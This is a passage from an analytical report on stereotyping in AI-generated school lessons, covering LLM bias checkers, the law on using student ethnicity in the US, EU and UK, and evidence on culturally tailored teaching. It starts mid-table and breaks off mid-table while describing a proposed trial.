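| Female and male | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Asian and White | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Black and White | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.69 |

GPT-4o judged gender stereotypes fairly well but judged stereotypes about Hispanic people poorly. Claude did no better, so using a critic from another company does not necessarily avoid shared blind spots. Llama's judgments matched people's much more often for the Hispanic names. Eloundou and colleagues conclude that other companies' models weren't substantially better overall, which is fair, but a school with many Hispanic students would have had good reason to try Llama. The samples were small (the gender comparison used 50 pairs), so these results are rough, and all three models date from 2024.

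The critic, GPT-4o, was also oversensitive at first. When the researchers told it which group had received which answer, it called nearly any difference a harmful stereotype. It often did so again after they swapped the groups, although the two judgements couldn't both be right. They reduced the problem by hiding the groups and asking GPT-4o to work out which answer would stereotypically go to which group.

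A lesson checker could have the same problem. If its input identifies the student as Mexican American, it may flag any mention of food. Without other information about her, it can't determine whether a mention of tacos is based on a stereotype or on her Saturday job. One solution is to remove the ethnic label from the teacher's request, give the request to the checker, and have it list every cultural detail in the draft that isn't in the request. The teacher can then decide whether those details belong, so the checker doesn't have to judge what counts as a stereotype.

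### A bias checker from the University of Leeds

For her doctoral thesis at the University of Leeds, *Artificial Intelligence for Bias Detection in Higher Education Online Content*, Bin Shiha (2026) built and tested a complete checker that looks for ethnic and gender bias in passages from university teaching materials in the humanities. It is based on GPT-4o mini, which she trained further on 146 labelled passages.

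The checker also uses retrieval, which means looking up relevant examples and adding them to the model's prompt. It works like this:

1. The software converts a passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with 220 labelled examples.
2. It selects the three closest examples. If the best match is close enough, the model gets all three, with their labels and the reasons for them. Otherwise it judges the passage without help.
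3. The model labels the passage "Bias", "Potential Bias" or "Not Bias". It also names the type of bias, quotes the words responsible and explains its decision.
4. The software deletes any quotation that doesn't appear in the passage. If a verdict of bias has no quotation left to support it, the software asks the model again, up to three times.
5. The user sees the verdict alongside the retrieved examples, and can give feedback on it.

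Bin Shiha tested several versions on 37 passages. To count as correct, a version had to choose the right label and, for a biased passage, at least one right type of bias:

| Version | Correct |
|---|---|
| Majority label of the three closest examples, with no language model | 62% |
| GPT-4o mini without extra training | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini with extra training | 81% |
| Extra training and retrieval | 78% |
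| Extra training, always using the three examples | 59% |

The difference between 81% and 78% is only one passage, so retrieval had no clear effect on accuracy. The last version did much worse, which suggests that examples can mislead the model when they don't closely match the passage.

The trained model without retrieval never flagged a neutral passage, but it labelled 5 of the 13 "Potential Bias" passages "Not Bias". It also missed a historical account that repeatedly called a man "the Indian" and linked him with wickedness and unpaid debts. The model treated the account as factual and labelled it with full confidence. Stereotypes in lessons are often implied in the same way. The taco problem, for example, contains no statement about Mexican Americans, so a checker has no obviously biased sentence to quote.

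Bin Shiha also ran the trained model on 223 extracts from data science lectures, and it flagged one. In that extract, a lecturer explains that a badly drawn graph makes people in India look very short when they aren't. Bin Shiha counts this as a correct detection, but it looks more like a false alarm, since the lecturer was correcting the impression.

The accuracy figures may also be less meaningful than they look. All three annotators agreed on the label for only 8 of the 37 passages, and the trained model matched them on 2 of those 8. To reach 81% overall, it must have been right on 28 of the 29 passages where the annotators disagreed. Bin Shiha attributes the low agreement to how subjective the labels are. But people found those eight passages clearest, so a good checker should have labelled them most accurately.

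Another concern is that GPT-4o labelled 150 of the 220 examples and wrote another 38, while people labelled only 32. The checker, also an OpenAI model, therefore relies mostly on GPT-4o's labels and examples when it looks up what counts as bias. If GPT-4o had also written the worksheet, a stereotype it fails to detect could pass through every stage.

Examples written by people from the relevant communities would be a more independent source. If Pakistani teachers had described what children do at Eid, a checker could compare the egg hunt with their description and find no match. The volunteers who compiled name lists for Azime and colleagues did similar work on a smaller scale. But a collection of such examples would mainly help catch false claims about a culture. A checker couldn't use it to tell whether a custom suits a particular girl, or whether every student with the same label got the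 same custom.

### What a teacher can catch

The teacher is usually the last to see a draft before the students do. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* recommends checking everything for accuracy, bias and appropriateness, and starting from the school's existing curriculum instead of asking for new material. It advises against using AI for behaviour plans, special education plans and progress reports, because these draw on information gathered over a long time and the tools have only a little of it.

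Common Sense Media also says that new teachers need extra oversight, because they may be comfortable with the technology but lack the experience to judge what it produces. It suggests choosing tools with some "friction", meaning points where the teacher has to stop and evaluate the output. This advice is sensible, but it is based on assessments of the tools, not on a test of how many faults teachers catch.

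A teacher is probably best at catching lessons that don't suit the student, which is the fault software is worst at catching. She may know that the girl films skateboarders and finished simple fractions last year. Walkington's teachers, for example, noticed that seventh graders don't buy curtain rods.

Teachers find it harder to catch errors about a culture they don't know, like the egg hunt at Eid. Asking colleagues helps, but careful readers sometimes disagree about subtler cases, as the Leeds annotators did.

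The behaviour-plan test showed that even a teacher who knows the culture well can't see a pattern in one draft. Comparing two drafts isn't enough either, because they may differ by chance, as in the ECE example, and she could end up blaming a tool that treats everyone the same.

### Comparing saved outputs by group

Someone has to save the outputs and compare them to find patterns. In the earlier example, tacos appear in 30% of the problems for Mexican American students and 10% of the rest. With about 60 problems from each group, that difference has roughly an 80% chance of being statistically significant. A teacher who makes one tailored problem a week for each of five Mexican American students would have 60 after twelve weeks if she saved them all.

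Detecting a difference between rates of 12% and 10% would take about 3,800 problems from each group. Only a large school district or the software company could collect that many. A gap that small might not matter in how often problems mention tacos, but it could matter in how often the tool leaves out the hardest question on a worksheet.

Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, argue that fairness depends on context, so organisations that deploy a general-purpose model should run their own fairness evaluations and disclose information about their users and how they personalise the system. That makes sense for schools. An education company knows that its tool writes fifth-grade fractions problems, so it can check what matters for that task, which OpenAI's fairytale test can't do.

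Comparing outputs by group normally requires knowing which group each student belongs to. A company can avoid needing this information by running a counterfactual test on its own saved requests, as OpenAI did.

But this method can't detect a stereotype that the teacher put in the request, such as an assumed interest in soccer, because the stereotype will be in both versions. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their study, which couldn't measure the effects of differences between groups of users in what they write about and how they write.

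Finding that kind of pattern requires comparing the lessons received by real students of different recorded ethnicities. The software company may not need to see those records, because a district could match the saved lessons to them and send the company only the totals for each group. This might not work in a small school, because a total for three students reveals a lot about each of them and covers too few students to show a pattern.

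A gap between groups in these totals could come from teachers' requests rather than from the tool. If a district's Hispanic students are more likely than other students to be learning English, their teachers will probably ask for simpler wording more often, and their worksheets will be easier to read on average. To isolate the tool's effect, the district would have to compare students whose teachers asked for the same thing, which makes each group even smaller.

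## Rules on using students' ethnicity and testing for bias

A district that compares lessons by ethnicity, or a company that puts ethnicity into its prompts, needs to know whether the law allows it to give a student's ethnicity to a model, and whether anyone has to check that the model treats groups equally. Neither American nor EU law currently seems to require such a check for most tools that write lessons, but state schools in Britain may have to do one.

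### Title VI and tools that know a student's race

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money, which includes almost every American public school. It also protects students with shared ancestry or ethnic characteristics, so it covers students described by a label like "Mexican American".

Title VI covers how schools treat students, while FERPA, the main federal privacy law for student records, covers what data schools share. FERPA doesn't give ethnicity extra protection, and it generally lets a school share records with a contractor working under its control. So a school can often lawfully give a student's race to a software company, but it may violate Title VI if the software then treats students differently because of race.

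In November 2024, the U.S. Department of Education's civil rights office published *Avoiding the Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which explained how these rules apply to AI. The document had no legal force of its own. It gave examples of complaints that the office would probably investigate (21, according to K-12 Dive). None of the examples about race involved a tool that writes lessons, but two are still useful here.

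In one example, a high school buys software that predicts which students will drop out, based partly on whether they belong to a racial or ethnic minority. The software flags many Black and Hispanic students, and an assistant principal excludes every flagged student from college visits.

In the other, a school bases punishments on software that estimates how likely a student is to commit a serious offence. The software doesn't receive the student's race, but it relies on the records of a school that has punished Black students more harshly. When parents complain that Black students tend to get high scores, the principal tells them to trust the software because it isn't given anyone's race.

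The office treated both as possible cases of different treatment, for which it often used a three-step test:

1. Did the school treat a student differently from a similarly situated student of another race?
2. If so, can the school give a legitimate, non-discriminatory reason?
3. If it can, is that the true reason or a pretext?

Suppose a feedback tool copies each student's race from school records, and two students hand in the same essay. The Black student gets more praise and less advice about the argument, roughly the pattern Tan and colleagues reported. The students are similarly situated because their essays are identical. Even if the school called this personalisation, race was the only basis for it. Good intentions probably wouldn't protect the school, since courts generally treat an explicit use of race as intentional even when nobody meant harm.

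The rules differ for language because Title VI requires schools to help students who are learning English, so a tool may have to treat them differently. In another of the office's examples, English learners spend an hour a week on a "personalized learning" program while a teacher works directly with their classmates, and after two years their English hasn't improved. The office objects because the help is poor, not because it is separate. But a school can't use "Hispanic" as a stand-in for "learning English", as the models in the feedback study seemed to do.

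The department withdrew 118 guidance documents on 3 December 2026. Klein (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools* that the AI guidance was among them. Education Secretary Linda McMahon wrote that the department would no longer rely on the documents as statements of its policy or its interpretation of the law, according to Knott (2026) in *ED Rescinds “Outdated” Guidance Docs*.

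Title VI hasn't changed, so a school that enters students' races into a tool faces much the same legal risk as before, but it has less information about how the department would view a complaint.

Another withdrawn document described how cultural competency training and investigations of racial disparities could be lawful under Title VI. The department called the document "intentionally misleading" (Modan, 2026, *Education Department rescinds 118 guidance documents*). Such training and investigations aren't automatically illegal now, but a district can no longer cite that document if someone objects.

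### The end of the disparate impact rule

The department removed its regulations on disparate impact with effect from 24 July 2026, a change that matters more for tools that treat groups differently without being told anyone's race. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking policy harms one racial group more than others, whatever the school intended. The law firm Nixon Peabody's *Department of Education ends disparate impact enforcement under Title VI* (2026) explains that a school with such a policy had to show that it was necessary and that no less discriminatory alternative existed. Students and parents had been unable to sue under these regulations since a 2001 Supreme Court ruling, so enforcement depended on the government.

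The U.S. Department of Education argued that the old rules let demographic data alone establish a violation, which pushed schools to consider race to balance their figures. It also argued that Title VI has only ever prohibited intentional discrimination. Walsh and Sawchuk (2026), in *Education Department Scraps Longstanding Discrimination Rules*, note that in 2001 the Supreme Court called that reading of the statute "beyond dispute", though the Court assumed without deciding that regulations could go further.

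The claim about data alone seems overstated, because a school could defend its policy. Catherine Lhamon, who ran the civil rights office under Presidents Obama and Biden, told Walsh and Sawchuk that the office had sometimes found no unjustified impact. Still, a school might have changed its discipline policy just to avoid an investigation, and that is part of the department's objection.

Sixty civil rights and education groups condemned the change in a joint statement, the National Center for Youth Law's *Civil Rights Groups Condemn Department of Education Final Rule* (2026). They replied that discrimination isn't always explicit and that a neutral policy can harm some groups while the school ignores better alternatives. Lhamon added that intent is harder to prove. Ray Li of the NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund argued that even without active enforcement, the earlier rule had made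 districts check their policies for unequal effects.

Li's argument applies especially well to AI, where unequal effects may be the only evidence available. Suppose a tool writes simpler explanations for students at mostly Black schools because each request includes the school's name. Before July, federal officials could have asked the district to justify using the tool or find a better one. Now they would need evidence of intent. In 1979 the Supreme Court held that intent means choosing a policy because of its effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. So a district that discovered the gap and kept the tool might not be violating Title VI, though ignoring the gap could count as some evidence of intent.

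The discipline software in the 2024 guidance is a similar case. The civil rights office had been willing to investigate it as different treatment even though the software wasn't given data on students' race. Now that both the guidance and the disparate impact rule are gone, parents would have a harder time getting the department to act on such a complaint.

It is harder to say whether a tool that responds to a student's name is using the student's race. In Common Sense Media's test of behaviour plans, only the student's name changed. A parent could argue that giving students different plans because of their names is different treatment by race, and the district could answer that it never asked the tool to consider race. No court seems to have decided a case like this about a classroom tool.

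The July rule may not last either. The department issued it without asking for public comment, and Nixon Peabody expects legal challenges. State laws still apply, and the firm lists California, New York, Illinois, Massachusetts and Rhode Island among the states whose laws may cover unequal effects.

Schools can still collect data and look for gaps between groups. Nixon Peabody notes that they must keep compliance data for the department anyway, and that the data can help them defend against a claim of intentional discrimination. They need to be more careful about how they respond to a gap. Ma (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to limit fixes for systemic racism in schools* that the department has told schools it is illegal to consider race when writing discipline policies, even if one group is suspended more often. A district that told a model to go easier on Black students would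 risk a complaint. Removing names from all requests would be much safer, because it treats every student the same way.

### European Union

EU data protection law (the GDPR) puts ethnic origin in a special category, along with health and religion, so an organisation can't process it without a specific exception, such as explicit consent. Consent is hard to rely on in schools, because parents may not feel free to refuse. A request that can't be linked to a particular student may fall outside the GDPR, but the model could stereotype just as easily when answering it.

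The EU's AI Act adds rules for "high-risk" systems. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the relevant part of the Act. Its education category covers systems intended to decide admissions or placements, evaluate learning outcomes (including to steer a student's learning), assess what level of education someone should receive, or detect cheating in tests. This is how the tools discussed so far would probably fit:

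| Classroom tool | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Writes a worksheet or story that a teacher asked for | Probably not |
| Translates a lesson or changes its names and foods | Probably not |
| Drafts a behaviour plan | Probably not, unless it also does one of the listed tasks |
| Comments on an essay without grading it | Unclear, since comments can evaluate learning |
| Grades essays | Yes, in most cases |
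| Uses a student's results to choose the next exercise | Yes, in most cases |

The behaviour plan is the most worrying entry, because bad advice about an aggressive child could do far more harm than a word problem about tacos. The Act also exempts some systems that do only a narrow or preparatory task within a listed use, but not if they profile individuals. The European Commission has drafted guidelines with practical examples, which may make borderline cases clearer, and it says it may update them.

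The high-risk rules won't apply to education until 2 December 2027, because a July 2026 amendment delayed them from 2 August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems already on the market by then will be exempt until their makers substantially modify them, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Developers of high-risk systems will then have to examine their data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, but makers of ordinary worksheet generators won't.

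The same amendment made voluntary bias testing easier. Previously, the Act's allowance for using sensitive data to find and correct bias covered only developers of high-risk systems. It now extends to other AI systems and models, provided the data is strictly necessary. The safeguards Orrick lists include considering synthetic or non-sensitive data first, restricting access, and deleting the data promptly. Orrick notes that the amendment doesn't oblige anyone to test.

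A counterfactual test fits these conditions well because its students are invented. A company would have a reason to use real students' ethnicity only to look for patterns that such a test can't detect, such as stereotypes in teachers' own requests.

The Act already bans systems that infer students' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. An EU university therefore generally couldn't use the camera-based tutor that Sun and colleagues proposed.

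### United Kingdom

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and it protects ethnicity data in much the same way. Its exception for monitoring equality lets an organisation use this data to check whether groups receive equal treatment, but not to make decisions about a particular person. A school could probably rely on this exception to compare saved worksheets by ethnicity, but not to tailor a worksheet to one student.

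Britain still bans indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact, under the Equality Act 2010. The Act exempts the content of the curriculum but not the way a school teaches it. Giving one ethnic group easier explanations would presumably count as teaching. It's less clear whether a stereotyped maths problem would count as teaching or as content.

State schools must also consider equality in everything they do. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached the same duty by not checking whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The software's maker kept its training data confidential, but the court held that this didn't excuse the police. The ruling is probably the closest any of these places comes to a legal duty to test a classroom tool, although courts may expect less checking of a worksheet generator than of police surveillance.

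The Department for Education's product safety standards for generative AI in schools, first published as "expectations" in January 2025, cover matters like filtering, privacy and security. The department also asks developers to test products with a diverse and realistic range of users. But the standards don't explain how to compare what students of different ethnicities receive or how large a gap is acceptable, so a company could follow them carefully and still miss a pattern like the one in the behaviour plans.

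### Making a bias test a condition of purchase

Schools could also require testing before they buy AI tools. In *Our children need more protection from the AI that is teaching them*, Knox (2026) proposes that any AI tool that teaches, assesses or tracks children should have to pass a bias test to be eligible for a district contract. Most American districts already check a product's privacy before buying it, and Knox would add the bias test to that check.

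The bias test would have two parts. An evaluator would give the tool nearly identical student work, changing the name and the signs of the student's background in the writing, and compare the responses. The evaluator would also examine which stereotypes the tool repeats and whose history it covers in full. A tool that failed either part would lose its eligibility.

Knox contrasts this with existing state laws. Oklahoma's law, which she considers stronger than most, requires an educator to review AI-generated content before it reaches a classroom. That review should catch some bad worksheets, but not differences between groups.

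The proposal seems sensible, but its value depends on details Knox leaves open. The test would have to cover the tasks teachers will use the tool for, because a tool could give fair essay feedback and still write biased behaviour plans. It would also have to cover explicit labels if the tool receives student records. Changing the way a student writes is trickier than changing a name, because when an evaluator rewrites an essay in a dialect, some differences in the feedback may be reasonable responses to the new text. Someone has to decide in advance which differences are reasonable.

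Rules on testing for bias also need to list the groups to test. The evidence so far doesn't support Knox's argument that a tool that is safe for the children most at risk is safe for every child. StereoTales found that models stereotype different groups in different languages, and a tool that passes a test with Black and White names could still fail with Hispanic ones.

If a tool fails only when the gap between groups is statistically significant, a company can improve its chances of passing by running a very small test. Suppose that 20% of behaviour plans in each group leave out advice on calming the student down. With 50 plans per group, the margin of error on the gap is about 16 percentage points, so finding no gap would be weak evidence that the groups are treated alike. With 2,000 per group, it is about 2.5 points. A better rule would set the largest acceptable gap, say five points,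 and require enough data to rule out anything bigger. It would also have to allow for the number of comparisons, so that a fair tool doesn't fail by chance.

Some differences should be allowed. If a teacher asks for a problem about Eid, it should differ from one about Easter in content but not in difficulty. A tool that gives every child the same stereotyped story would pass the first part of Knox's test, so the second part needs reviewers from the groups portrayed and a rule for handling their disagreements.

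A passing result would also go out of date quickly, because companies often replace the model behind a product. A contract would need to name the version tested and require a new test when the model changes. Small districts can't do all this themselves, but a state or a group of districts could run one test and share the results.

In the United States, the legal risk of a bias test would depend on what it measures. Requiring that every racial group receive equally difficult work on average might look like the racial balancing that the Education Department objects to. A rule that the same work must get the same response, whatever the student's race, should be easier to defend because it requires equal treatment.

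## Whether cultural tailoring helps students, and when it reinforces stereotypes

A tool could pass every bias test and still write lessons that don't help students learn. There is fairly good evidence that some culturally relevant teaching improves students' results, but nearly all of it comes from courses and materials that people developed themselves. Hardly anyone has tested whether AI-written material does the same.

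### A year of ethnic studies

The best-known result comes from San Francisco, where teachers developed a year-long course on the histories and experiences of ethnic minorities. Dee and Penner (2017), in *The Causal Effects of Cultural Relevance*, studied 1,405 students at schools that assigned ninth graders to the course if their eighth-grade average was below 2.0 (a C). Students just below that cut-off are much like students just above it, so a jump in results at that point is probably due to the course. Dee and Penner estimate that taking the course raised attendance by 21 percentage points and grades by 1.4 points on a four-point scale, roughly the difference between a C and a B+.

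They call these effects surprisingly large, which may be partly due to the method. Because not everyone followed the assignment, they in effect divided the jump in grades at the cut-off by the jump in enrolment. A later study reports the jump in grades as 0.27 points. If that figure and their estimated effect on grades come from the same version of the analysis, falling below the cut-off raised enrolment by only about 20 percentage points, so the division multiplied any error in the 0.27 by about five.

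That later study, *Cultural Relevance at Scale* by Bisht, Bonilla and colleagues (2026), covers the course's spread to more of the district's schools and teachers. It followed 24,246 students from sixth to twelfth grade, of whom 4,615 took the course. The researchers compared the change in each student's grades after the course with the grades of students who never took it. Average grades rose by 0.17 points, and the share of students with a D or F in any class fell by 5.6 percentage points. The rise in grades is much smaller than 1.4 points but still large for an education programme.

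These students were not assigned to the course at random. Those who took it in ninth grade already had falling grades, which Bisht and colleagues think makes their estimate conservative. But if counsellors recommended the course to students after a bad year, some of those students would have recovered anyway. When the researchers instead compared students who took the course with others whose grades had followed a similar path, they still found a gain of about 0.2 points. They also checked whether the course had better teachers, and found no similar gain among students who took other subjects with those teachers.

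Latino students gained 0.25 points, Black students 0.23, White students 0.19 and Asian students 0.12. If the benefit came only from students seeing their own group in the lessons, White students should have gained very little. Students gained most in maths, which the course didn't teach.

Every student took the same course, so no teacher or computer had to decide what a Mexican American student would like. The course also changed much more than content. Students discussed inequality, worked with people in their communities and had repeated chances to reflect on their own values. These results are good evidence for that kind of teaching, but they don't show whether replacing Sarah with María in a fractions problem has any effect.

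Results from elsewhere are mixed. Dee and Penner describe two studies of Mexican American studies courses in Tucson, Arizona. The state's education department found no evidence that the courses improved test scores, while a later study of about 8,400 students found better results among those who took them. In a smaller experiment, researchers randomly chose one of two eighth-grade classes to take a semester-long "Emancipatory Education" course. Students in that class felt more connected to school and more motivated, but their achievement didn't improve. With only two classes, any difference between them could be due to something other than the course.

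### Smaller changes to books and problems

A 2012 trial of *Math in a Cultural Context* is closer to the maths problems in this report. Jerry Lipka and colleagues at the University of Alaska developed the curriculum with Yup'ik elders and teachers. One unit for second graders teaches grouping and place value through a trip to gather eggs, and another teaches measuring and graphing through berry picking. Ellen Kisker, Lipka and colleagues randomly assigned Alaskan schools to use these units or their usual materials, and students taught with the units did better in maths.

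This is probably the best evidence that cultural content can help with maths specifically. But the units were complete lessons built on things people count and measure, and they came with their own teaching methods, so they have very little in common with a standard worksheet that has Yup'ik names added.

Some evidence supports cultural fit in reading too. *Study shows reading culturally relevant books improves students' comprehension* (2020) describes research led by Tanya Christ at Oakland University. Minority students understood books better when the characters, places and events matched their cultural and personal backgrounds. Such a match requires more than a shared ethnic group.

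Good trials of swapping only the names, foods and settings in word problems are hard to find. Suchdev and Lovato say that cultural context has a "powerful effect" on how students engage with these problems, but their study tested language models, not students.

Changing a problem's setting to suit a student's hobbies has stronger evidence behind it. In a trial published in 2013, Candace Walkington randomly assigned 145 ninth graders to ordinary algebra problems or to versions of the same problems about interests they had reported, such as sports, music or films. The trial changed the problems in one unit of a computer-based course. Students with the tailored versions solved problems faster and more accurately, and struggling students benefited most. The tailored group was still better at writing equations after returning to ordinary problems.

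People wrote those problems, and each student's own answers determined which ones they got. The trial is therefore better evidence for giving a girl who skateboards problems about skateboarding than for giving her problems about tacos because of her ethnicity. Walkington and colleagues' 2026 study had no control group, so it can't show whether the benefit carries over to AI-written problems.

### AI material tailored by culture

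The few studies in which AI tailored material to people's culture don't isolate the effect of culture. For *MirrorStories* (2024), researchers generated 1,500 short stories that incorporated a reader's name, age, gender, ethnicity and interests, along with a moral. Twenty-six judges found the personalised stories more engaging than both human-written and model-written generic ones. These ratings can't show whether ethnicity contributed anything beyond the reader's name and interests, and they measured engagement rather than learning.

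Jain and Braden (2026), in *The Incorporation of AI-Enabled Culturally Relevant Narrative-Based Learning Pedagogy to Engage Students*, studied two ninth-grade science classrooms in a mostly African American and Latino school. One teacher used AI-enhanced lessons to teach climate change and other topics through culturally relevant stories. Exit surveys and students' work suggested that students were more engaged and confident than with conventional lessons. That may be right, but a case study of one teacher can't separate the effect of the cultural content from that of the storytelling, the AI or the novelty.

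Amiri (2026), in *Rethinking the Textbook*, comes closest to measuring learning. For four weeks, 78 seventh graders studied ecosystems, some with AI-generated chapters that could include culturally adapted examples and the rest with a fixed text. The AI group averaged 78% on the final test, and the fixed-text group averaged 68%. But the groups weren't randomised, and the AI chapters could also vary in reading level and language. Students using them spent 35 more minutes a week on the material, which alone might explain much of the gap.

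Stanford SCALE's *Impact* page lists 166 randomised studies of AI in education. None of the 90 or so most recent mentions tailoring material to students' culture in its title. The closest is a study of how gender bias in a model's suggestions passes into students' writing.

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned students to AI material tailored to their culture and measured what they learned. Claims that such material works rely on evidence from human teaching or from tailoring lessons to students' hobbies.

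### How talking about a group can make it seem fixed

Even accurate and friendly statements about a group can encourage essentialism. In 2012, Marjorie Rhodes, Sarah-Jane Leslie and Christina Tworek showed four-year-olds and adults a picture book about Zarpies, an invented group whose members differed in race, age and sex. Some participants heard statements about the group, such as "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs," while others heard statements about individuals, such as "This Zarpie is scared of ladybugs."

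The researchers then asked questions such as whether a baby born to a Zarpie but raised by someone else would grow up with Zarpie traits. People who had heard the general statements were more likely to treat the traits as inborn. In another experiment, the researchers led some parents to think of Zarpies this way, and those parents made more general statements about Zarpies to their children. Such beliefs could therefore pass from parents to children through ordinary conversation.

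This suggests that "Ana's family makes 24 tacos" is safer in a lesson than "Mexican American families make tacos for birthdays." But each individual in the picture book had a different trait, so the experiment didn't test what happens when many examples share the same one. If thirty worksheets describe thirty Mexican American families who all make tacos, children may conclude on their own that Mexican American families make tacos.

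In 2019, Alexander Noyes and Frank Keil found that general statements about a group's biological traits led people to believe its members share an inherent nature, while statements about social conditions, such as being underpaid, suggested other explanations. A history lesson about why many Mexican Americans worked on farms may therefore do less harm than praise for them as naturally hard-working.

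Messages in favour of diversity can have a similar effect. Leigh Wilton, Evan Apfelbaum and Jessica Good (2019) had 165 students at Rutgers University read a short text that praised differences between groups, one that emphasised what people have in common, or one about research on campus. The students then rated statements about race, such as "No one can change his or her race—you are what you are" (quoted in Pacific Standard's *Research Suggests Exposure to Multiculturalism Prompts People to Inflate the Importance*).

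Students who had read about valuing differences scored higher on essentialism than those who had read about similarities. They didn't score significantly higher than the third group, so the text about similarities may have reduced essentialism instead. In a second experiment, with 150 adults online, the text about differences led to higher scores than both alternatives. These studies were small, and the participants were adults who answered straight after reading. Nobody knows how long the effect lasts or whether a maths problem would cause it.

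Leslie, Bono and colleagues (2020) combined 296 sets of results on people's attitudes to diversity. Those who favoured multiculturalism tended to be less prejudiced (a correlation of −0.32) and to stereotype less (−0.17). This may be because less prejudiced people find multiculturalism more appealing, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that valuing cultural differences generally makes people more prejudiced or more likely to stereotype. The analysis didn't cover essentialism, so it can't rule out that a person could feel warmer towards a group and also become surer that its members are all alike.

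In an experiment published in 2010 by Angélica Gutiérrez and Miguel Unzueta, people who had read a multicultural message preferred members of racial minorities who liked basketball and hip-hop to those who liked surfing and country dancing. This suggests that a class that often hears praise for Mexican traditions might become kinder to a girl of Mexican descent who helps at a taco stand than to one who skateboards.

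### Whether reminders of a stereotype lower scores

The argument that the "struggling Maria" stories cause psychological harm relied on stereotype threat, the idea that people perform worse when they worry about confirming a negative stereotype. Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson reported in 1995 that Black students at Stanford did worse on a hard verbal test when told that it measured their ability.

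This effect looks smaller and less reliable in later studies. In 2018, Paulette Flore and colleagues tested 2,064 Dutch high school students, using an analysis planned in advance, and found no effect of gender stereotypes on girls' maths scores. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Oren Shewach and colleagues found only a small effect in conditions like those of real high-stakes tests. Neither result rules out an effect on Black or Hispanic students in some American classrooms. Dee and Penner note that exercises meant to protect students from stereotype threat have narrowed achievement gaps in several randomised trials, though the results depend on the setting.

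Even if the effect is real, it would apply to only some stereotyped content. A story in which Maria needs help with maths could remind a Hispanic girl of a stereotype about her ability. It's much less obvious why a problem about tacos would do so, unless she already takes it as a sign that the school expects less of her.

### Three policies a school could adopt

A school could reasonably respond to this evidence by leaving students' ethnicity or culture out of its requests to a language model, including it with safeguards, or including only what students choose to share.

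The best argument for leaving identity out is that nobody has shown that giving a model an ethnic label helps, and there are several reasons to expect harm. The San Francisco results are compatible with this policy, since everyone took the same course. The usual objection is that models then fall back on the Western default described earlier. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often gave English-centred answers even when writing in other languages, but that stating the cultural context made the answers significantly more local, because the models already had the relevant knowledge.

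Supporters can reply that a teacher doesn't have to assign cultures to students to use material from different cultures. She could ask a model for ten problems set in ten communities and give all of them to the whole class. That would broaden the default material without guessing what each student likes, although a particular student might still find nothing familiar in it.

Ethnicity matters a great deal to many students and affects which practices they grow up with, as Gutiérrez and Rogoff accept, so there is a case for using it carefully in teaching. If a school never takes ethnicity into account, those students have to raise the subject themselves. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (2025) argues that developers should make models better at using identity carefully. It concludes that current models know some facts about cultures and can imitate some differences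 between them, but can't reliably reason as a local person would.

That is a good reason to improve the models before relying on them. Even with a better model, a teacher would have to ask the student which customs apply to her, and once the teacher knew, the student's ethnic or cultural label wouldn't add much.

Using only what students volunteer about themselves avoids most of these guesses, and Walkington's 2013 trial is at least indirect evidence that it can improve learning. The policy's main weakness is that students can only ask for what they already know about. Few ninth graders would have requested a year of ethnic studies, however much they gained from it. A child who has learned to keep her home life private may also mention nothing except video games. Supporters can answer that the policy covers only tailoring individual worksheets, and that a school can still teach everyone about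 a community's history.

### A Yup'ik girl whose culture is missing

Suppose a Yup'ik girl in Anchorage uses AI-written maths worksheets at school. Several children in the problems get money from the tooth fairy, but nobody gathers eggs or picks berries.

If the school leaves identity out, nothing changes for her. Asking for more variety might help, but a general request for "ten communities" could easily miss a group of a few tens of thousands of people.

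Adding the label "Yup'ik" would at least bring up the subject. But the model could give her an igloo, which comes from another culture, like the Korean neighbour's kimono. A teacher new to Alaska might not question it.

The school could instead ask the girl. If she says she picks berries with her grandmother and sorts them into buckets, that is a good subject for a fractions problem. But a seven-year-old shouldn't have to represent her people to a computer, and she may prefer a problem about Minecraft.

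The Alaskan units suggest a better approach for this case. Elders and teachers decide what to share, and they can keep some knowledge out of the software altogether. The school gives the model what they share as source material, and the whole class uses the resulting problems. The girl sees something from home in her schoolwork without anyone having to tell the model who she is, and her classmates learn about it too. The drawback is that somebody has to do this work for each community.

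### A boy who doesn't identify with his recorded group

A boy whose father's parents came from Argentina and whose mother is Filipino may speak no Spanish and feel closer to his mother's family. For federal statistics, American schools have generally counted a student like him as Hispanic, whatever other race his family reports. If parents decline to answer, staff have had to choose a category by observation.

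Here, leaving identity out works well. He loses little unless he would have enjoyed a problem about his Filipino grandmother's cooking.

A tool that uses the record would misidentify him from the start, even if its content about Argentina were accurate. The label might also do harm. Lee, Wilton and Kwan (2014), in *Essentializing Ethnicity*, told some people to check one ethnicity on a form and others to check all that applied. Minority participants who could check only one distanced themselves from activities that express their background. One experiment with a form can't establish the effect of a year of worksheets, but a boy who keeps getting problems for "Hispanic" students might lose interest in both sides of his family.

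The tool could show the student the label and let him change it. That would be a safeguard if he felt free to use it, but many children wouldn't correct an adult's record about them. Asking him what he likes to do is easier. He can mention his grandmother, his football team or nothing at all, without having to choose an ethnic group.

### The trial that is missing

To find out whether AI tailoring helps, researchers could randomly assign fifth-grade classes to one of five kinds of maths problem for a semester:

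| Problems | What the writer or model knows |
|---|---|
| Textbook | Nothing about the students |
| Broad mix | No student's identity, but a request for settings from many communities |
| Group label | The ethnic group on the student's record |
| Own details | What the student chose to write about their week |
| Another student's details | What a student in a different class wrote |

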